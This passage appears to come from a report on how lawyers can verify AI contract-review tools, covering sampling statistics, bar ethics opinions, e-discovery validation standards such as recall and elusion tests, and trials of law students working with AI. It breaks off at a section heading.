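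This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For samples of 20 or more, it is about 3 divided by the sample size. The table applies it to a set of 2,000 contracts and a single question, such as whether each contract has a change-of-control clause. The reading times assume 56 minutes per contract, the average for junior lawyers in Onit's 2024 comparison.

| Contracts checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers this would mean in 2,000 | Reading time |
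|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 | 19 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 116 | 47 hours |
| 59 | 5.0% | 99 | 55 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 | 93 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 20 | 279 hours |
| All 2,000 | – | – | 1,867 hours |

A tool that passes 50 checks may well have made no errors in the set, so the bound of 116 wrong answers is not an estimate. But the lawyer can't rule out that many errors on this evidence, and a report that describes the tool as "100% accurate in testing" would mislead the client.

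If the lawyer finds a single mistake in 50 contracts, the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 9.1%, or about 183 contracts. If the lawyer then improves the prompt, a fair test needs fresh contracts. A clean result on the same 50 would be weak evidence because the lawyer wrote the new prompt with those contracts in mind, much as Addleshaw Goddard tuned some of its prompts on the contracts it used for scoring. Even fresh samples mislead if the lawyer keeps drawing them until one comes back clean, since one eventually will by chance.

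The arithmetic also holds only if the checker notices every error. Junior lawyers in Onit's comparison found 85% of the issues. If a checker caught only 85% of the tool's mistakes, the bound for 50 clean checks would rise from 5.8% to 6.8%. Reading the contract before the summary, as in the ABA's example, should help the checker form an independent view.

### Why misses need a larger sample

The figures above include both misses and false extractions. A lawyer worried about misses should count only the sampled contracts that contain the clause, because those are the only ones in which the tool can miss it.

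If 5 of the 50 contracts have a change-of-control clause and the tool finds all five, the lawyer has tested for misses only five times. The upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. If 10% of the whole set has the clause, that is 200 contracts, and the tool could have missed about 90 of them. If the tool makes no false extractions in the other 45 contracts, the upper bound on that error rate is 6.4%. The sample therefore tells the lawyer more about false extractions, which the lawyer would catch anyway by opening the source spans, than about misses.

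To lower the bound on misses to 5%, the lawyer needs 59 contracts that contain the clause. If 10% of the contracts have the clause, finding 59 means reading about 590. If only 1% have it, the entire set contains 20 examples, so no sample can reach 59.

A firm can partly get around this by testing the tool on contracts from earlier deals that it knows contain the clause. It can also search the new set for typical phrases and check whether the tool found the same clauses. Both methods supply examples with little effort, but old deals may use different wording, and a phrase search finds conventionally worded clauses, which are probably the easiest for the tool to find.

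When a review product presents its answers in a table, a lawyer who checks 50 contracts across 30 columns has checked 1,500 cells but only 50 answers to each question. Fifty correct answers on governing law are no evidence of accuracy on liability caps, where the CUAD audit found far more errors.

### Choosing which contracts to check

The bound holds only if the lawyer picks the contracts at random. The first 50 files in a data room (the online folder where a seller puts its documents) may all be recent leases on one template. A tool that handles that template well would pass the test but might fail on the supplier agreements in the next folder.

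A random sample of the whole set avoids that, but it can leave small and important groups almost untested. Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the contracts into groups and sampling each group separately. In this invented example, the 2,000 contracts consist of 40 with the target company's largest customers and suppliers, 240 poor scans and 1,720 standard forms.

| Group | Contracts | Share of a random 50 | Upper bound if clean | Checked in a stratified sample | Upper bound if clean |
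|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customers and suppliers | 40 | 1 | 95% | All 40 | None left unread |
| Poor scans | 240 | 6 | 39% | 59 | 5% (12 contracts) |
| Standard forms | 1,720 | 43 | 6.7% | 59 | 5% (85 contracts) |

Under the stratified plan, the client pays for the reading of 158 contracts instead of 50, which takes about 100 more hours. The number of errors that might remain falls only from 116 to 97, but none of the 97 can be in the largest contracts, and at most a dozen or so can be in the scans, where text recognition is most likely to fail.

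A lawyer can also divide the contracts by whether the tool reports a clause. If it reports a change-of-control clause in 200 of the 2,000 contracts, someone will read those 200 passages anyway, so the sample should come from the 1,800 contracts where it reports none. If a sample of 59 turns up no missed clauses, as many as 89 of the 1,800 contracts could still contain one. With a sample of 299, that number falls to about 18. American litigators use similar checks on documents that software has set aside as irrelevant.

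### When to test again

A test result applies to the tool as it was on the day of the test. A single follow-up prompt greatly improved Addleshaw Goddard's results. A vendor's update could improve or worsen results by as much, and the customer might not hear about it.

The ABA's example describes a lawyer who "previously tested" the tool. Testing beforehand helps a lawyer choose a product and write the prompts, but to verify a particular review, it is safer to run the tool on all 2,000 contracts, save the results, and check a sample of them. The lawyer is then checking the same answers that will go into the report, and a later update to the tool cannot change them.

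A new sample is needed when someone rewrites the prompt for a column and runs it again, or when documents of a new type arrive. Sellers often add files to a data room until shortly before signing, and a sample of commercial agreements taken in the first week doesn't cover finance documents that arrive in the fourth.

Firms can also keep a fixed set of contracts with known answers and run it through the tool every month. A sudden drop in the score would show that an update had made the tool worse. This check takes little effort, but it can't replace a sample from the current deal, because the new contracts may be harder.

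### The dispute over the example

On 4 May 2026, the National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* criticized both the contract example and the sentence that follows it. In that sentence, the ABA committee suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The article calls such experience a weak basis for trust because tools change constantly. It notes that the committee describes AI as "a rapidly moving target" and cites a study in which legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

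The critique is right about past experience, and in contract review there is a further reason to agree with it, because users can easily overlook the clauses a tool misses. Someone who has used a tool for a year without seeing it miss a clause has learned very little about how often it does, unless they also read contracts the tool had marked as lacking that clause.

The critique objects that the contract example leaves out the risk in the matter, the importance of the contracts, the consequences of a missed provision, whether the subset represents the whole, and changes to the software between the test and the review. It would accept subset testing for "limited triage or first-pass review". For reliance beyond that, it calls for recent tests of the actual tool, workflow and documents.

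Defenders of the example can answer that manual reviewers also make mistakes. If juniors read all 2,000 contracts and overlooked change-of-control clauses as often as the juniors in Onit's comparison overlooked issues, they would miss 30 of the 200. They might well do better, since finding a clause is easier than judging it against a playbook. But a firm that insists on full manual review rarely samples its reviewers' work to measure how much they miss.

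Full review may also cost more than the client will pay. At the $74 per contract that Onit calculated for junior lawyers, 2,000 contracts would cost about $148,000. Mississippi's ethics committee says lawyers would have no reason to use these tools if they had to repeat all of the tools' work by other means. Murdoch's account of British practice suggests that, without a tool, many of the contracts would have gone unread.

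An unread contract and one that only a tool has read look different to a client. If the lawyers report that they read 200 of 2,000 contracts, the client knows that the other 1,800 are unchecked. If they run a tool on the rest and report that none contains a change-of-control clause, the client will rely on that. A firm that samples should therefore tell the client how many contracts a lawyer read and how many errors the sample could have missed.

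The competence rule, Model Rule 1.1, does not require complete manual review either. It requires the thoroughness "reasonably necessary" for the work, and under a comment to the rule, the attention required depends partly on what is at stake. Rule 1.2(c) also lets a lawyer and client agree on a narrower job if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. But the ABA's passage on verification mentions only the tool and the task, so a lawyer who read it alone could miss that the stakes matter too. The critique therefore applies more to the ABA's example than to the rules behind it.

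Better sampling fully answers the objection about representativeness, since random selection within groups is designed to solve that problem. It also answers the objection about updates if the sample comes from the finished results. It only partly answers the objection about stakes. A sample can show that the error rate is probably below 5%, but someone still has to decide whether 5% is tolerable. An error rate is no help with a contract that brings in a third of the target's revenue, so a lawyer should read it.

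Even a good sample leaves two problems. Rare clauses do not appear often enough to test, so the lawyer can either search for them in some other way or tell the client about the uncertainty. The sample also tests only whether the summaries are accurate. It does not show whether the buyer should ask for a lower price because of what they report, and the ABA committee does not let lawyers leave that kind of judgement to a tool.

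### How state bars treat verification

Mississippi's opinion, from November 2024, adopts the ABA's contract example word for word. It tells lawyers to treat AI as a "virtual assistant" and to "trust but verify". The National Law Review's critique objects to starting from trust and says lawyers should treat every output as unverified until they confirm it. In bulk review, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because a lawyer who distrusts the tool still can't confirm 2,000 summaries one at a time without losing its benefit, and has to decide how many to check.

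Alabama's 2026 opinion cites Opinion 512 repeatedly but is stricter in tone. It describes a nationwide consensus that lawyers must never accept AI output at face value, and compares an AI draft to a first-year associate's first draft. Its best practices include checking AI-generated factual summaries against the source documents, with no exception for large sets. Read literally, this would require a lawyer to open all 2,000 contracts, although as a best practice it probably leaves some room for judgement.

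The Alabama State Bar also recommends keeping a record of which tool the lawyer used, when, for what, what it produced and how the lawyer verified it. Anyone judging a sample later would need these details, and would also need to know how the lawyer chose the contracts. The bar recommends reviewing a tool's published accuracy rates before using it, but lawyers should treat these with some scepticism because vendors produce most of the published figures for contract review. Retesting fits well with the advice to reassess tools periodically, including the reliability of their output.

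Other states mostly use general language. A 2025 Texas opinion warns against "unthinking reliance" and tells lawyers to always verify the accuracy of a tool's responses, according to NetForLawyers. Oregon's opinion from the same year treats the technology much like a nonlawyer assistant whom the lawyer must supervise. The Alaska Bar Association says Texas, North Carolina, Kentucky, Florida and several other jurisdictions have reached conclusions similar to its own.

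None of this language sets a numerical standard for verification. "Always verify" can mean checking each answer or checking the tool's work as a whole by a sound method. The distinction hardly matters for a court brief, because a lawyer can look up every case in it, but it matters a great deal for 30,000 cells. Many of these opinions focus on false citations, so they may not have been written with bulk contract review in mind.

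### Rule changes in Colorado and California

Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to add AI to its ethics rules when its Supreme Court approved amendments on 8 January 2026. *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), by three lawyers and judges closely involved in the work, calls the changes "modest and neutral". A new paragraph in the introductory note warns that technology's growing role does not reduce lawyers' responsibilities. A new comment to Rule 1.1 lists ten other rules that AI may affect and states that relying on technology does not lessen the duty to exercise independent judgement. Neither addition addresses how much AI output a lawyer must check, so Colorado lawyers are as free to sample as before.

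California came closer to ruling sampling out. In March 2026, a State Bar committee proposed a comment under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext observed that the comment made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. Under it, a lawyer who relied on 1,950 unchecked summaries would have had trouble showing compliance, however good the sample of 50 was.

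The committee changed the text after public comments. The June 2026 version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires professional judgement over "all aspects" of the use of technology, including inputs and outputs, but requires verification only of legal authorities that the lawyer cites. Deciding to check a stratified sample is an exercise of professional judgement, so this version is much easier to reconcile with the ABA's example.

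"All aspects" is still vague. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, argues that the phrase could include hidden computational steps that no lawyer can inspect. Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer writing in a personal capacity, rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as general rules. He would base the amount of review on factors such as the importance of the task, how well the answer can be traced to its source, whether the result goes outside the firm, and the consequences of an error.

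These factors would support light checks on a column of renewal dates with source spans, and heavy checks on change of control in the largest contracts. Morris also wants lawyers to look at material intermediate steps. In contract review, one such step is sorting files by type. If software files a supply agreement as a lease, the lawyer may never ask the right questions about it, and checking the answers in the lease table would not reveal the mistake.

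The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026. Separately, the state legislature passed SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September. The law forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs and correct errors in any material they use (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Like most California statutes, it should take effect on 1 January.

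The law requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally verify every citation in it. Since the legislature required only reasonable steps for other work, there is a good argument that a well-designed sample can satisfy the law for a set of contracts. It is only an argument, because "reasonable steps" is a new phrase that the law doesn't define. A lawyer who found an error in the sample would also struggle to defend correcting that one contract without checking the others for the same mistake.

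### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) writes a binding code for solicitors in England and Wales, and those who break it can face fines or proceedings before a disciplinary tribunal. The code requires solicitors to provide a competent and timely service, keep clients' affairs confidential, and give clients the best possible information about costs. Solicitors who supervise others must do so effectively and remain accountable for the work done through them.

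This is close in substance to the Model Rules, and the code does not set a sampling rate either. The supervision paragraph refers to managing "others" who provide legal services, a word that fits people better than software. That makes little practical difference, because the duty of competence covers the service the client receives, however the solicitor produced it.

The SRA also regulates firms, whereas most American states discipline only individual lawyers. A separate code requires firms to have effective systems for supervising clients' matters and to identify and manage material risks to the business. If a firm told its staff to check ten contracts per deal, however large the set, the SRA could question both the policy and the conduct of the solicitor who followed it.

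Solicitors must also be able to justify their decisions to the regulator. For a bulk review, that would mean explaining why the firm checked these contracts and not others, how high the error rate could still be given the result, and why that rate was acceptable for this client. If a solicitor had checked 50 contracts from one folder and found no errors, the only explanation for choosing those contracts would be that they were the easiest to reach.

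## Document review in litigation: the error rates lawyers and courts accept

Ethics rules mostly leave lawyers to decide how much error to tolerate, and two surveys suggest what they would choose. In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai surveyed 72 lawyers who use AI, alongside its test of contract drafting. LawSites reports that only 6% required 100% accuracy before using a tool, while 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. A year later, the legal information company LexisNexis published a British survey of 543 legal professionals. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that 83% were concerned about "inaccurate or fabricated AI-generated information", up from 57% at the start of 2024.

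These results are compatible, because people often use things that worry them. In the British survey, 94% of respondents used AI for legal work. Lawyers can also tolerate errors they expect to catch. When LegalBenchmarks.ai asked what would make lawyers use AI more, 35% put easier checking first and 21% put better accuracy first. A lawyer who rereads every draft can use a tool that is wrong one time in ten and still worry about missing an error.

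The American figures come from a small group that had already chosen to use AI, and 6% of 72 is about four people. Accuracy is also a poor guide to bulk review. The tool in the 1,000-contract example is 97% accurate, which most of these lawyers would presumably accept, yet it misses five change-of-control clauses. Neither survey's published results separate mistakes a lawyer can see from clauses a tool never reports.

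In American lawsuits, lawyers have had to negotiate over that kind of unseen error. During discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other's requests, known as responsive documents. A large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails. Its opponent sees only what the search found, so the two sides argue about how much it missed and sometimes agree on an acceptable error rate.

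### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

Lawyers searching their own files can badly misjudge what they have missed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a company's defence in a large lawsuit. The defence team used an IBM program called STAIRS to search just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, by keyword.

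In Blair and Maron's study, the two principal defence lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. They wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron measured recall, the share of relevant documents that the searches found, for 40 of the requests, and it averaged 20%.

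Blair and Maron had to sample documents that nobody had retrieved to find what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the file was relevant, so a random sample would have contained very few relevant documents. They instead sampled the parts of the file where they expected to find some, and the lawyers judged these documents without knowing the searches had missed them. Their estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the file, so the true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

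The lawyers' confidence is understandable. On average, 79% of the documents they received for a request were relevant, and they could not see the documents the search had missed. Blair and Maron checked whether this high precision had misled them. Average precision was 85% when a lawyer was satisfied with the first batch, but the difference from the overall average was not statistically significant.

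The searches failed mainly because people cannot predict the words that other people will use. More skill or involvement might not have helped much. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches, their recall averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Technology-assisted review

By 2011, litigators could use technology-assisted review (TAR) instead of keyword searches or teams of people reading every document. Lawyers mark some documents as responsive or not, and software uses their decisions to rank or classify the rest. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared TAR with manual review.

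The study used the results of a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents responsive to invented requests. Law students and professional reviewers judged samples of the same documents by hand, and a senior lawyer settled disputes over those judgments.

Across five requests, the teams using software averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the manual reviewers averaged 59% and 32%. The software teams read only about 2% of the collection. The gain in precision is well established, but the gain in average recall was not statistically significant. The manual reviewers' recall was far lower on two requests and about the same on the other three.

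Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had rejected. They judged that 65% were responsive on any reasonable reading and 4% were debatable. Whether the rest were responsive depended on how the senior lawyer had defined the request. In a search for evidence of document destruction, reviewers had rejected an email from someone who expected to be "shredding 'till 11am".

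Cormack had worked on the University of Waterloo's entry, which supplied four of the five software-assisted results, so he was partly evaluating his own system. The comparison also covers only two teams, and less skilled users might have done worse. But the exercise's organisers reached a similar view after four years of results, concluding that several teams had achieved recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured", in a passage quoted by CloudNine, an e-discovery company.

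Judges soon accepted the method. In 2012, Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving it, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and told lawyers they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig" (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). By 2015, a New York federal court had called a party's freedom to use TAR "black letter law", meaning settled law (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026).

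### How lawyers validate a review

Lawyers can begin validation before the software has worked through the whole collection by marking a control sample themselves and comparing the software's decisions with their own. Early validation is especially important for generative AI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that a generative AI review is no longer iterative once the prompts have run over the collection, so lawyers have to test and revise the prompts first.

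EDRM's *Case Study* (2025) describes one way to test a document review tool. The team used a first set of hand-picked documents to see whether it could teach the tool a concept, and a second to see whether the tool had learned it or only memorised the examples. A third, representative set showed how the tool would perform in practice. The sets were small, so the team counted documents instead of calculating recall.

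After the review, lawyers estimate how much it missed. A 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, sets out the steps in unusual detail. Grossman signed it as special master, an expert the court appoints to help manage a case.

Under the order, the party divides its documents into three groups: those it identified as responsive, those a human reviewer rejected, and those the software excluded without anyone reading them. It takes a random sample from each group, 3,000 documents in all. A lawyer who knows the case reads the combined sample without knowing which group each document came from. The table applies the method to a hypothetical collection of 200,000 documents.

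| Pile | Documents | Sample size | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| Excluded by the software | 170,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 5,100 |

The recall estimate is the number of responsive documents found, divided by the estimated total:

18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 500 + 5,100) = 76%

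At 95% confidence, this recall estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 72% to 80%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the last row, where each responsive document in the sample represents 85 in the pile.

Sampling the discarded documents in this way is called an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, here 60 out of 2,000, or 3%.

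Under the Illinois order, recall of around 70% to 80% is "consistent with" an adequate review, but recall alone does not determine whether the review is adequate. The opponent also receives copies of the responsive documents that the review missed, unless they are privileged (protected as confidential legal communications). If the missed documents are numerous and add something new, the review continues. If they are duplicates or of marginal interest, a lower recall may be acceptable. The parties discuss the results, and if they cannot agree, the special master decides.

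A party that uses only human reviewers must pass the same kind of test, using a sample of 2,500 documents that its reviewers rejected. A federal court in Virginia began its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), issued in a case about peanut farmers, with almost the same wording.

The Illinois recall estimate covers only the documents left after keyword searches and other filters. If the keywords retain 80% of the responsive documents, a reported recall of 80% means that the opponent receives 64% of them. Contract reviewers face the same problem if someone leaves a folder out of the upload.

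### Generative AI in the courts

Parties have since argued over both the measure and the sample size. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 copyright case, they disagreed about whether to validate a search by recall or by elusion, according to the law firm Sidley. OpenAI proposed 95% confidence with a margin of five percentage points, and the plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of two. The usual formula for the sample size is:

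n = 0.25 × (z ÷ e)²

Here e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.33 for 98%. OpenAI's proposal therefore required about 385 documents, and the plaintiffs' required about 3,400.

The choice of measure can matter more than the sample size. If the review in the invented lawsuit had found 3,000 responsive documents instead of 18,000, the elusion rate would still be 3%, but recall would be only 35%. Elusion measures only the discarded pile, so it does not reflect how many responsive documents the search found.

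A February 2025 agreement between the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Tesla covers generative AI used in place of lawyers to decide which documents are responsive. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Second Stipulated Order Re* (2025), the parties must try to agree on a "statistically sound methodology" for measuring recall. They set no minimum recall, but they agreed that neither side may withhold a document it knows to be responsive just because its search missed it.

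In July 2026, the same court decided *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and used a tool called Relativity aiR to classify the results. People then checked samples from each category.

The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the output, but did not object to the AI making these decisions. The judge refused the request because the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents involved, 204,444, and not to any specific deficiency. Toal and colleagues think the sampling and validation made LinkedIn's process defensible, but the plaintiffs never saw the results of those checks.

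Under the ruling, an opponent needs evidence that documents are missing before it can demand the figures that would best show whether any are. It may still find gaps in other ways, for instance if a witness mentions an email that LinkedIn never produced. But Berman and colleagues note that one day later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, a different judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

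Parties who want firm numbers can agree on them in advance. In *James v. Cerebras*, another July 2026 case in that district, authors accuse an AI company of training models on pirated books. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the parties' agreement, which the judge made into an order. A party that uses AI to decide which documents are responsive must disclose all its prompts, and any changes to them within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents for a large collection.

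Under the order quoted in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the elusion rate (the share of documents set aside as not relevant that are in fact relevant) "shall not exceed 3%". If it does, the parties must confer and take corrective measures, according to Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. The party conducting the review must also report its recall and precision, and check for invented content and misclassified documents.

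Twigger, a discovery lawyer, considers these terms unusually demanding and says she would not have agreed to them. She says courts have generally focused on whether the process was reasonable, and that recall of 70% to 80% has usually been defensible. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the case with *Schulte*, where the plaintiffs had not secured a right to such figures in advance.

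Some critics doubt that the familiar statistics are enough for generative AI. Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing at a legal technology conference approved an AI review based on its recall and precision. Recall gives every document the same weight, so a review with 80% recall may still have missed the most important email in the case. The Illinois order partly addresses this by letting the opponent read the missed documents in the sample, but the opponent still won't see an important missed document outside it.

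### An elusion test on 1,000 contracts

A buyer's lawyers can run the same test on a contract review. In the running example, the tool leaves 878 contracts unflagged, and five of them contain a change-of-control clause. The elusion rate is 5 out of 878, or 0.6%.

Suppose the lawyers read a random 100 of the 878 and recognise every clause they see. The chance that the sample contains none of the five missed clauses is:

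(778 ÷ 878) × (777 ÷ 877) × (776 ÷ 876) × (775 ÷ 875) × (774 ÷ 874) = 55%

They therefore have only a 45% chance of finding even one. The estimate they would report depends heavily on luck:

| Missed clauses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses among the 878 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 35% | 9 | 92% |
| Two or more | 10% | 18 or more | 84% or less |

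The true figures are five misses and 95% recall, but no sample of 100 can produce them. If the lawyers find no misses in the sample, they can still calculate, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 26 misses, which would mean recall of at least 79%. Many litigators would accept that, but the buyer would complete the purchase with up to 26 unknown change-of-control clauses.

The lawyers would have to read 395 contracts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. This would take about 370 hours at the 56 minutes per contract that junior lawyers averaged in Onit's comparison, and would turn up only two or three of the five on average. The lawyers would have to read about 870 of the 878 contracts to have a 95% chance of finding all five. An elusion test estimates how many clauses the review missed but doesn't identify the contracts that contain them, which a buyer needs to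 know.

Adopting the 3% limit from *James v. Cerebras* would not protect the buyer either. If the tool missed 27 of the 100 clauses and made 27 false extractions, it would leave 900 contracts unflagged and pass with an elusion rate of exactly 3%. For rare clauses, a low elusion rate mostly reflects how few contracts contain the clause. If only 10 of the 1,000 contracts contained it, a tool that never reported it would pass with an elusion rate of 1%.

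### Why a deal needs a different standard

The 70% to 80% range partly reflects how hard it is to decide which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier study in which human assessors disagreed so often that its author put the practical limit for any search at about 65% recall with 65% precision. They regard recall of around 70% as about the best anyone could reasonably achieve when people disagree this much. Lawyers can also disagree about contracts, but whether an agreement contains a change-of-control clause is usually a much clearer question than whether an email is relevant to a dispute. The clauses missed by a contract tool with 75% recall are therefore mostly ones that lawyers would agree are there.

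Documents in a lawsuit overlap. Several people may have received the same email, and a fact may appear in a report, a presentation and the minutes of a meeting. A party that finds 80% of the responsive documents may therefore have found nearly all the important facts. Contracts overlap less. If a supplier can end its agreement when the company changes hands, that right may appear in only one clause of one contract out of 1,000, and a reviewer who misses it there will not find it in the others.

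The legal duties also differ. In discovery, federal rules require a reasonable inquiry and allow courts to limit searches that cost more than they are likely to be worth. A party can meet this standard and still miss responsive documents. Clients also limit what they spend on due diligence, but a buyer can lose a supplier over a missed clause even when the search was reasonable. If the lawyers find the clause in time, the buyer can ask for the supplier's consent or offer a lower price.

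An opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for gaps in the other side's search, and sometimes a right to see the validation results. If the opponent shows that documents are missing, the court can order another search. In a deal, nobody has this role. The seller has little reason to check how well the buyer's tool performed, and the supplier may not read the clause in its own contract until after the sale. The buyer's lawyers have more reason to search thoroughly than a litigant that must hand over documents that may hurt its case. But the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study also wanted the documents for their own client, and they stopped after finding 20% of the relevant ones because they had no sign that they should continue.

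A buyer can supply some of the missing scrutiny by agreeing with its lawyers in advance how large the sample will be, who will check it, and what will happen if the checker finds a miss. The checker should not know which contracts the tool flagged, as in the Illinois order. A rule that any miss leads to further reading would be more useful than a fixed limit on the elusion rate. If the tool missed one clause because a supplier used unusual wording, the lawyers can search the remaining contracts for the same wording and may find the other four without reading all 778.

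## Experiments on reliance: do explanations help lawyers catch errors?

No matter how a firm samples a tool's output, it also depends on its lawyers to notice wrong answers as they read. Researchers have run several randomised trials of people doing legal work with AI, nearly all of them law students. Most of the trials measured how good the work was and how quickly people finished it, which only indirectly shows how well they catch a tool's errors.

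*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, in which sixty students at the University of Minnesota completed four tasks typical of junior lawyers, with or without GPT-4. One task, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was to draft a contract between a homeowner and a house painter. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved their work only slightly and unevenly, and the least skilled gained the most. In an earlier experiment with law school exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped the weakest students and made the strongest do worse.

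In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two tools from 2024 with 127 students. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, and o1-preview is an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Each student completed six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool. The figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which describes the working paper.

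| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain in the four tasks that improved | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved in five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in the students' work | 3 | 11 |

The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyse one document they had been given, the task most like reviewing a contract. Otherwise, evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Neither tool improved students' work on the one contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

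Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that students using Vincent handed in work with about as many hallucinations, or invented content, as students without AI. These counts exclude hallucinations that students noticed and removed, so they don't show what share people catch.

Few trials have studied practising lawyers, and none published so far seems to test whether they catch errors in AI contract review. Autor (2025) registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, in which up to 350 patent lawyers would draft and criticise patents with and without a specialised tool, but the registry lists no results. Harvey reported that lawyers did better with its tool than without it, but did not say how many took part.

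### Checking court files with cited quotations

The experiment closest to bulk contract review concerns debt collection. If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, a California court can rule for the company that sued, but court staff must first check that the file, which averages about 55 pages, meets a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked them to check real files against seven requirements. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI tool's recommendation on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations from the file.

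The tool, which used GPT-4.1, first picked out quotations from the file. Software then searched the file for each quotation, replaced it with the original wording, and discarded any it could not find. The model wrote its recommendation from the remaining quotations. This removes invented quotations before a reviewer sees them, but the model can still choose the wrong passage or misread the right one.

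Students with the tool were 26% faster and judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the other group. The table shows the five requirements that some files failed.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool | Defects found, alone and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
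| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Amount matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 and 17 of 18 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 and 3 of 6 |

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When checking the last payment date, students without the tool wrongly rejected about 42 files, and students with it about 23. Across all five requirements, students found 67 of 89 defects without the tool and 75 with it, but six of the eight extra defects came from the check on the amount claimed. On the other four requirements, they found 56 defects without the tool and 58 with it. These numbers are small, but they are little evidence that cited quotations greatly help reviewers find problems they would otherwise miss.

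Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without the tool avoided. Averaged over all seven requirements, the tool alone was right about 93% of the time. If students had corrected most of the other 7% and accepted every correct recommendation, they would have scored above 96%. They scored 94%, so they must also have introduced errors by overturning at least about 3% of the correct recommendations.

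The students were new to this work and had up to ten minutes per file. Experienced contract lawyers might do better at both accepting and rejecting answers. Worledge and colleagues discuss only one earlier test with practising lawyers. It involved four specialists in software licences and measured time savings but not accuracy.

### What each kind of explanation leaves hidden

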